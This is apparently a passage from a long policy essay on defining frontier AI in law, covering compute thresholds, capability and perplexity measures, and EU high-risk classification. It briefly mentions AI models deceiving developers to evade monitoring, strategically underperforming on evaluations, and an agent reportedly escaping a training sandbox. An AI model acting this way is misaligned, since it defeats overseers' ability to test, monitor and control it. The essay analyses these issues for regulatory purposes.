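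The provider of a model above the compute threshold can try to rebut the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification to show that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might argue, for example, that a long and inefficient training run produced a model well behind the current leaders. The provider writes the description, as a patent applicant does, but has to persuade the Commission, which can reject arguments it finds insufficiently supported. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can also ask for a reassessment, but it has to wait at least six months after the designation and give new reasons.

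SB 53 does not let regulators include a model below its compute threshold or exempt one above it. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but only legislators can make them. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. A developer whose training compute falls below the threshold can therefore rely on it more safely in California than in the EU, whether the low total was deliberate or accidental.

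### Claude models under 10²⁶

Many important models may now fall below California's threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's statement that many used "considerably less". It also reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

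Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. This matters because SB 53 attaches some duties to the developer and others to the model.

Under SB 53, Anthropic is a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the compute threshold. Given its revenue, it would then be a large frontier developer, which has to publish its risk framework and protect whistleblowers. Training smaller models afterwards does not change that. But the duty to publish a transparency report before release applies to frontier models, so it does not apply to a Claude model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The definition of a reportable safety incident also refers to frontier models. If the smaller model deceived Anthropic to get around monitoring, SB 53 would not require a report, though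 it might if a larger model did the same.

A company whose models were all trained with less than 10²⁶ operations would have neither set of duties, however rich the company or capable its models. The revenue test wouldn't change this, because it only separates large frontier developers from other frontier developers. A law based on a company's size or spending could still cover it.

In the EU, by contrast, the duties apply to each model, and the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the figure in California and New York. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is at eight times the EU threshold. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that Anthropic's leading models have fallen below 10²⁵, although "considerably less" than 10²⁶ sets no lower limit.

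The evidence points to drift rather than deliberate avoidance. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which developers would want even if no threshold existed. Avoidance by Japanese car makers was visible because their cars clustered just past each weight threshold. A developer avoiding the Californian threshold would similarly have a reason to stop just short of 10²⁶, rather than far below it. Anthropic also published the information itself. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports a claim by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that a federal bill written by Anthropic would set its frontier threshold at 10²⁵. A company trying to stay under 10²⁶ would be unlikely to propose a threshold ten times lower. Figures for individual models, or internal documents about the threshold, could change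 this assessment.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The findings do not mention frontier models that a large company trained with less compute than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A year later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. Depending on how legislators draft them, these standards could cover models both above and below the threshold.

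### Why legislators still count operations

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. SB 53 imposes lighter duties, which makes an inaccurate threshold easier to accept. It also relies on companies to disclose how they manage risks and gives public bodies the means to check, an approach that GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) traces to the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues.

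One advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can usually tell before training starts whether a model will cross it, because large training runs need months of planning and reserved hardware. Officials can then ask about security and testing while the model is still in training, whereas a test of capabilities has to wait until there is a model to test.

Someone with access to the developer's records can also check the figure. If a developer used 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 32 days, which an auditor can compare with cloud bills, electricity use and job logs. Outsiders without such records make much less accurate estimates, so compute can be checked reliably only if the law gives someone the right to inspect them. Kaplan remarks that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically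 been too high.

Thresholds have also kept the number of regulated companies small. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and none known to exceed 10²⁶. They estimated that training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP costs around $100 million, which most small firms and universities can't afford.

Critics reply that training compute is a simple measure but a poor guide to risk. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues, in Ansari's summary, that the relationship between the two is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that a threshold encourages providers to optimise models to fall below it without making them less dangerous. Anthropic's disclosure supports Hooker's point more than Wachter's, since the company's models fell below California's threshold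 without any sign that it was trying to avoid the law.

Ansari argues that compute thresholds remain a useful first screen but are not enough on their own to regulate AI. That seems right, but a screen works only if it catches most of the models that need a closer look, and a threshold of 10²⁶ now misses some of the most capable ones. A lower threshold would catch many of them, but better algorithms would keep reducing the compute needed, and cheaper hardware would bring more small companies above the threshold. Sacks made the second objection to the reported 10²⁵ bill, warning that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Legislators could limit that effect by adding a revenue test, as California did, though a small company with a dangerous model would then have fewer duties.

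## Definitions of frontier AI by capability, and who applies them

If training compute is becoming a weaker guide to what a model can do, a legislator might prefer to define frontier AI by capability. AI companies have made voluntary promises that define it this way since 2023. They have decided for themselves which of their models the promises cover, and outsiders have disputed several of those decisions.

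### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the document in which it normally describes a new model's risks and safety tests. A spokesperson explained that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch, as quoted by AllSides. No law required a system card at the time, but OpenAI had made two relevant promises.

In July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies told the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models that were more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", for which the text gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI signed a second set of commitments, which define frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

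The launch results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* show why these definitions did not settle the matter. In the table, o1 and o3-mini are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
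| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.2% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 86.9% |

GPT-4.1 was the best of the five at repairing software, and OpenAI advertised it as "a leading model for coding". In mathematics and science it was well behind the reasoning models, and Google and Anthropic had already reported software-repair scores above 60% for their models. If "frontier" means the strongest models overall, OpenAI could defend saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That is harder to defend if a model only has to match the leaders in one important capability to count as frontier, which is a possible reading of the Seoul text.

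The White House text is ambiguous in a different way. If "current" meant July 2023, GPT-4.1 was clearly in scope, because it was much stronger than GPT-4, which scored 86.4% on MMLU according to Understanding AI. If the frontier moves as companies release better models, GPT-4.1 was probably out of scope. The second reading is more natural, but it lets a company release a stronger model than any it had in 2023 without having to report on it.

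OpenAI had not previously made publishing a system card depend on whether a model was a frontier model. Two months earlier it had published a card for GPT-4.5, and in the first version it stated that this model, too, was not a frontier model, a sentence it then removed. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers because the new model performed as well or better on many key capabilities at much lower cost. In effect, OpenAI was asking customers to replace a model that had a system card with one that did not.

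Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards are the industry's main way of describing the safety testing a company has done. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a safety report more important. Their point about risk holds whether or not GPT-4.1 was a frontier model.

In May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, after initially planning to offer it only to software developers. It also opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a website with test results for several models. VentureBeat reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 on a standard test of whether it avoids unsafe answers, but 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). GPT-4o-mini and o3 scored higher on StrongReject. The other scores in the article concern factual accuracy,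 conflicting instructions and similar matters. None of them measures whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, which OpenAI's system cards for its leading models usually discuss.

Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, then gave a fuller explanation. He said that GPT-4.1 raised different safety questions from a frontier model because it introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3. This is a reasonable test, and outsiders could have checked GPT-4.1 against it if OpenAI had published it beforehand. They could not have done so on launch day, however, because OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1. No public evidence shows that OpenAI chose the description to avoid writing a system card.

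### An "experimental" release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and described it as its most intelligent model, so it could hardly deny that the model was at the frontier. It too published no safety document at first. Tulsee Doshi, a Google executive, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, once the model was generally available. By then Google had already opened the experimental version to all users of its Gemini app. Google published the card in mid-April.

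Google had relabelled the release rather than the model. People who use an "experimental" model face the same risks as people who use the finished product, and a duty to report at release protects them only if this kind of release counts. A company may still have good reasons to try out a model before it finishes the paperwork, and Doshi said Google had already tested this one for safety. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

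### OpenAI's own "High" level

A company can also dispute the meaning of a category it wrote itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets safety conditions for its models, has a "High" level for cybersecurity. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as High. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against its developers' wishes, for example by deceiving them, and that OpenAI released it without those safeguards.

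OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. The disagreement was about whether High cybersecurity capability alone was enough to require the safeguards, and the second condition depended on tests that OpenAI ran.

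Unlike the earlier two, this dispute had legal consequences, because California's SB 53 obliges large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken the law, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Without a similar rule for safety frameworks, a developer gains by writing its definitions loosely and interpreting them after seeing the test results.

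### Within a year of the best

Defining the frontier by measurement can take the decision about which models qualify out of the company's hands. When OpenAI, Google and others launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, it reserved the word "frontier" for models that exceeded the most advanced existing ones, so a model that only equalled the leader did not qualify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) quotes a later, broader definition, under which a general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities.

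GPT-4.1 would very probably have met this later definition. In April 2025 it would have been compared with models that companies had deployed by April 2024. GPT-4o came out after that cutoff, in May 2024, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 beat even it "across the board". So the same scores support opposite answers under two definitions from the same industry body.

Brundage and colleagues use nearly the same test for their proposed audits. They count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its results across many benchmarks are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". They include systems because a model often becomes more capable when a developer connects it to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. If a definition covers only models, a developer can have the bare model tested and sell the stronger combination, which is a form of splitting.

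A definition relative to the state of the art has a clear advantage over a fixed number, because legislators don't have to update it as models improve. It is also hard to avoid honestly, because a developer would have to sell a product more than a year out of date, and few could afford to.

But the size of the category depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the best score on some index rises from 150 to 164 in a year. Every model that scores 150 or more is within a year of the best. If the best score rises only to 152, the category shrinks to models between 150 and 152, although a model scoring 149 is equally dangerous in either case. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The speed does vary. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the research group's index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years it examined as in the previous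 two.

They also acknowledge that general benchmarks can miss a model that is dangerous in one field and poor at everything else, such as one trained on particular scientific data. They suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks, and meeting any one of them would be enough for a model to count as frontier. They concede that compute and revenue thresholds are more common in regulation because they are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

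Whoever applies the definition must also know what the state of the art is. The Forum compares a model with others that are "widely deployed", and outsiders can test those. Brundage and colleagues' wording doesn't exclude models that a company uses only internally. If those count, the frontier may be further ahead than the public knows, and only someone with access to every leading company could say which released models are within a year of it.

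### Which version, tested by whom

The Forum's definition does not name an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose independent auditors with access to confidential information, because companies are otherwise "grading their own homework". They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to conduct such an audit.

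Small choices in testing can change a score substantially. OpenAI notes under its GPT-4.1 results that GPT-4o's score on the science questions rises from about 46% to 54% if its final answers are picked out by another model rather than a simple text-matching rule. OpenAI also left out 23 of the 500 software-repair problems because it could not run them. Counting them as failures lowers GPT-4.1's score from 54.6% to 52.1%. These are ordinary technical decisions, and OpenAI disclosed them, but whoever makes such decisions could determine which side of a legal threshold a borderline model falls on.

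A model's name doesn't determine what the evaluator should test either. OpenAI was gradually adding many of GPT-4.1's improvements to the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so "GPT-4o" referred to different models in November 2024 and April 2025. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model or its software can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it when those conditions change.

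Companies have usually wanted high scores because they advertise them. Once a high score brings legal duties, they have a reason to want a low one on the tests that trigger those duties. A developer could submit a weaker version, make little effort to bring out a model's abilities, or train it to do badly on certain tasks. Brundage and colleagues also mention that more capable systems may themselves underperform strategically. An evaluator who sees only the answers will struggle to distinguish deliberate underperformance from real weakness, so access to the training records matters as much as the choice of test.

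### One number from many benchmarks

A single benchmark stops distinguishing between leading models once they all score near its ceiling. On MMLU, random guessing gives 25%, and GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. By 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. The practical ceiling is about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. According to Understanding AI, companies have since stopped reporting the score. A law that used MMLU scores to identify frontier models would now treat very different models alike.

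Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that it uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on one scale. In a simple version,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Take s = 1. A model with a capability of 1 should score 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and about 12% on one of difficulty 3. If an evaluator tests another model only on the harder benchmark and it scores 50%, its capability is about 3. The evaluator can compare the two models even though they did not take all the same tests, and can add harder benchmarks as old ones wear out.

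An index of this kind would suit a relative definition well, but it gives an estimate rather than a count. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, at 154, with a confidence range from 151.5 to 158.4. If the legal threshold were 155, it would fall within that range, and the score would not establish which side the model was on. A statute would have to specify whether the central estimate decides, or whether a model is covered unless its developer can show that it is below the threshold.

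A definition based on a capability index would also have to specify whose index to use. Epoch AI has described yearly improvement at the frontier as about 0.6 units, which is on a different scale from a score of 154. Anthropic runs its own version of the index, which can include internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot see. A developer allowed to choose the version, or the results that go into it, regains some of the discretion the measurement was meant to remove.

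### Perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity, a measure that requires no exam questions. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the evaluator records the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

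Suppose the test text has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, so the model's perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/16, so its perplexity is the cube root of 16, or about 2.5. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. The first model's loss is 1.39 and the better model's is 0.92.

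Lower perplexity indicates a more capable model, so a limit on capability would be a floor on perplexity. Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to go below certain levels, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, supported the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty.

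So far each company has measured its own models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that OpenAI published figures for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 (roughly 2% a year in perplexity) and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026 (roughly 14%). The figures describe each model after pre-training and before reinforcement learning, so this definition at least specifies which version to test. Unlike capability benchmarks, the measurement is also available before a company has a finished product.

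Comparing scores between companies is harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores depend on the training data and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one tokenizer treats a word as a single token and the model gives it a probability of 1/16, the perplexity is 16. If another cuts the same word into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/4, the whole word still has probability 1/16, but the perplexity is 4. An evaluator can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. Scores also depend on the test text, since a model trained mostly on code will predict code well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset.

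### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December 2026, in the post that disclosed how little compute most recent Claude models had used. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and wants to collaborate on shared measures, but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

The measure misses whatever a model learns after pre-training. Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index. The table combines figures from a Chinese news report on the post, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), and from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

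| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit just below GPT-4o's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable, with much of its advantage coming from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Perplexity is a worse test in this respect than California's compute threshold, which counts the compute used for reinforcement learning.

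Pachocki had already listed advances outside pre-training among the proposal's drawbacks. Larsen and colleagues reply that this gap makes a perplexity limit incomplete but not useless, since developers could add other limits later. The gap would be a serious defect in a legal definition, because a company could comply fully and still build the most capable model in the world, but their reply is fair for a voluntary agreement among companies that want to slow down.

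Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. With very little effort, a developer can change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives any token containing that letter a probability of zero, so if a Z appears in the test text, its perplexity is infinite, which is the worst possible score, even though the model could be extremely capable.

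An auditor would notice the missing letter at once, but subtler changes would be harder to judge. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company trains its model to predict several tokens at a time, adopts an unusual tokenizer, or uses data that worsens the score in a way that is hard to reverse. Each change could have an honest technical purpose. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and datasets, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities emerge. They expect auditors to catch egregious cases, and they still favour the limit.

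This way of avoiding a definition requires unusually little sacrifice compared with the others. Patent applicants who added hardware or technical steps usually gave up some of their monopoly, and Japanese car makers had to build heavier cars, but a developer that deliberately worsens its model's perplexity score may lose nothing that its customers would notice.

The last objection is that if a limit covers only pre-training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share this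 worry, because a company that later broke or left the agreement could use all the accumulated methods at once.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers that a limit is supposed to address, but they are harder to express as a single number. An evaluator would have to design tests for each and decide how hard to push the model. Measures that address the risk more directly seem to depend more on the evaluator's judgement, which makes the choice of evaluator more important.

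### Precursor traits

Some legislators would define the most advanced AI by what it can do, without comparing it with other models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with any of several listed "precursor" traits. It has not become law. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that is already on sale.

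Precursors appear in ordinary products long before anyone builds the thing they lead to, so a definition that lists precursors is likely to cover existing products. A ban on systems that can help design better AI would, read literally, cover any good coding assistant. A ban on systems that can escape from a controlled environment might also cover existing technology, since OpenAI says that one of its agents escaped from a training sandbox in 2026. Supporters could reply that a ban should start with current systems. That works if legislators mean to prohibit those systems, but not if they wrote the definition to describe future ones.

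Traits also vary in degree, and testers may find one in a model with tools and a long time limit but not in the same model without them. A ban would therefore have to state which version counts, who tests it, and whether they test it before training ends or only before release. The timing matters more for a ban than for a reporting duty, because by the time a test finds a forbidden trait in a finished model, the developer has already built it. In November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. It would cover fewer existing products, but legislators would still have to decide how much of the work an AI must do to count as the builder.

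## The EU AI Act's high-risk category and the provider's stated purpose

The EU AI Act's high-risk category depends mainly on what a system is for, whereas a ban on precursor traits would depend on what it can do. The provider states the system's purpose in its own documents, so a company that makes software for ranking job applicants can describe it in several ways, some of which carry far fewer duties than others.

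### Two routes into the category

The software first has to meet the Act's definition of an AI system. This is a machine-based system, designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It may adapt after release but does not have to.

An AI system can then become high-risk by two routes, both described on the European Commission's *Article 6* page. The first applies when the system is a product covered by the safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The camera that controls lift doors would become high-risk by this route.

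The other route covers specific uses, which Annex III lists in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its use is on the list.

Article 6(3) then lets some of the listed systems out again, if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. The provider must show that the system is intended to do at least one of four things:

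- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as a drafted text;
- detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as odd marks in a teacher's grading, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing files.

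None of these exceptions applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or performance at work. An Annex III system that does this is always high-risk. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes a warning that the rule "matters enormously for HR systems".

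### Who decides what a system is for

All four exceptions and nearly all the uses in Annex III depend on what the system is "intended" to do. The provider sets that intention in its own documents and must classify the system before putting it on the market. If customers later use it for something else, that is at most "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines separately as use outside the intended purpose.

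The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, an issue of the specialist newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted it by early December. Even the final version will not bind anyone, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

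In the draft, the European Commission tries to make a stated purpose harder to manipulate. Officials would read the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, advertising and technical documents together. If these present a system as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Any limit must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials, so a provider cannot rely on terms of service that forbid a high-risk use if its examples or marketing promote that use.

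The rule on bare disclaimers fits the Act well, because the legal definition of intended purpose already includes sales material. A brochure that contradicts the terms of service is as much a part of the stated purpose as the terms are. The rule on broad descriptions is easier to challenge, because under it a provider's silence can count as a statement of purpose, and because it relies partly on foreseeability, which the Act uses to define misuse. A provider with enough at stake might persuade a court that the Commission has gone too far, although one that advertises an assistant "for every office task" has arguably included hiring in its stated purpose.

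### One ranking tool, five descriptions

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 300 applications for a store manager job. A tool scores each CV out of 100 against the job description and lists the highest scores first. The recruiter reads only the top 20, so nobody looks at the other 280 CVs, though some of those applicants may be excellent.

The provider could describe the tool in five ways. The table gives the likely result for each under the wording of the Act alone and under the draft guidelines.

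| Description | Wording of the Act | Draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | High-risk | High-risk |
| Document search | Arguable | High-risk, because it ranks applicants by suitability |
| General assistant whose terms forbid hiring use | Probably not high-risk, unless other documents contradict the terms | High-risk if the marketing or examples promote hiring, or if only the terms exclude it |
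| Preparatory step | High-risk, because it profiles applicants | High-risk |
| Three separate modules | Unclear | High-risk as a whole |

A hiring tool that scores and ranks applicants falls under Annex III, which covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, in particular those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission gives a nearly identical tool, which also lists the "top 5 candidates", as an example of a high-risk system. The tool remains high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to their decisions. It also profiles applicants, since it evaluates how well each person would suit a job.

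**A document search.** The provider now calls the product a search engine for personnel files and the suitability score a "relevance" score. The Act's recitals give some support for this, because they mention searching as an example of a preparatory task. The Commission would also exempt a system that organises the information in CVs into a database for recruiters to search. However, it treats as high-risk a tool that searches CVs using a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist, even if the criteria are as simple as years of experience.

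The difference seems to be whether the software makes a value judgement. In the Commission's view, a system that labels files "useful" or "less useful", or gives them a score or rank, does more than a narrow procedural task. This is a problem for search engines, which have to rank their results. A tool that lists everyone with a food-hygiene certificate by date of application would probably be exempt. The supermarket's tool would not, because its relevance score is the old suitability score under another name. It is less clear whether a tool that sorts CVs by how many of the recruiter's keywords they contain would be exempt.

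Suppose the provider puts the same ranking function into a general assistant that also drafts letters and summarises reports, and forbids its use for hiring in the terms of service. Under the draft, that exclusion has no effect if the provider's website shows a manager uploading a folder of CVs. If the provider removes that demonstration and repeats the exclusion clearly in the instructions and sales material, the assistant probably falls outside Annex III, although it can still rank applicants as well as before.

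The supermarket might use the assistant for hiring anyway. A customer that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, so those duties would probably fall on the supermarket, which did not build the assistant and may not know how it was trained. Under the amended Act (EUR-Lex), the original provider must normally help the new one by supplying technical documentation, warning it of known failures and giving it access for testing. The original provider owes no such help if it clearly specified that customers were not to turn the system into a high-risk one. A well-drafted exclusion can therefore free the original provider from both the high-risk duties and the duty to help whoever takes them on.

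The provider says that the tool falls under the exception for preparatory tasks because it only prepares a reading list and the recruiter makes the decision. This may be literally true, but under the Commission's draft guidelines a task is preparatory only if it supplies general information, such as references to the relevant legal rules, rather than a recommendation or evaluation in a particular case. Adding a human reviewer does not change this, though it can under some hiring and credit laws elsewhere. The provider would have difficulty even if a court rejected the draft guidelines, because the Act itself denies the exception to systems that profile people.

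Suppose a provider builds a CV-ranking system from three modules. The first extracts qualifications and dates from each CV, the second calculates how closely these match the job description, and the third sorts a list by whatever number it receives. On its own, the first looks like a narrow procedural task. The provider could call the second a text-comparison tool, and the third need not process any information about people except their scores.

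If the three modules' combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission would assess them together, and any exemption for a single module would lapse. It would apply the same approach to AI agents that work through linked steps. A module can still be exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the examination of an individual case.

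This works well when one company sells three modules as a package. Responsibility is less clear if three unrelated companies sell one module each and the supermarket connects them. The combination would probably be high-risk, but the supermarket might be the only company with a provider's duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibilities pass along the supply chain.

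The general-assistant description is the most useful of the five to a provider that can defend it. A provider that relies on an exception concedes that its system is on the Annex III list, so it has to document its reasoning, register the system and show that the system does not profile anyone. A provider whose system is not intended for hiring has none of these duties, and the profiling rule does not apply because it covers only systems on the list.

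### Close cases in the draft

Some of the Commission's other examples classify products differently even though they could share most of their code. A system that an employment agency uses to match jobseekers with vacancies is high-risk. A tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is not, provided the jobseeker controls it and only the jobseeker sees the results. The distinction is sensible because an employer cannot use the second tool to reject anyone. It would be harder to defend if employers could pay the tool's owner to move their vacancies up the list.

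Software that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter has already decided which qualifications the job requires, but high-risk if the software determines them itself. A provider could remove that function to escape the category, but this would be deterrence rather than avoision because it would also remove a real risk. Software that learns from past hiring may demand qualifications that unfairly exclude people.

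Providers have more room to relabel credit-scoring systems. Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies. The Commission says that a system scoring the owner of an unincorporated business is not evaluating a natural person if it uses only business data. But a self-employed plumber's personal and business finances may be almost the same, and a refused loan affects the same household however the system is classified.

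### A taxonomy of avoision

Yew and colleagues sort the ways firms might avoid the Act into three tiers, based on how much of the Act still applies to the firm.

In the first tier, a firm tries to stay outside the Act, for instance by keeping its system at a distance from the EU market or by arguing that the system is not AI. It might also add a human "veneer", as Yew and colleagues call it. If software only gives advice that a person can ignore, the firm might argue that the software has no real autonomy and does not run entirely on a machine. They compare this with an argument about American medical-device rules, which a firm can sometimes avoid by having a medical professional review the software's output.

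The second tier uses the Act's exemptions, such as those for open-source software and for systems that exist solely for scientific research. Yew and colleagues recall that Japan used a research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. They also mention American companies that tried and failed to defend revenue-earning uses of other people's patents as experiments.

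In the third tier, a firm accepts that the Act applies but aims for a category with lighter duties. It might argue that its system is not high-risk, or arrange for another company to be the provider. The five descriptions of the ranking tool mostly belong in this tier, and the firm that makes the general assistant could do both at once.

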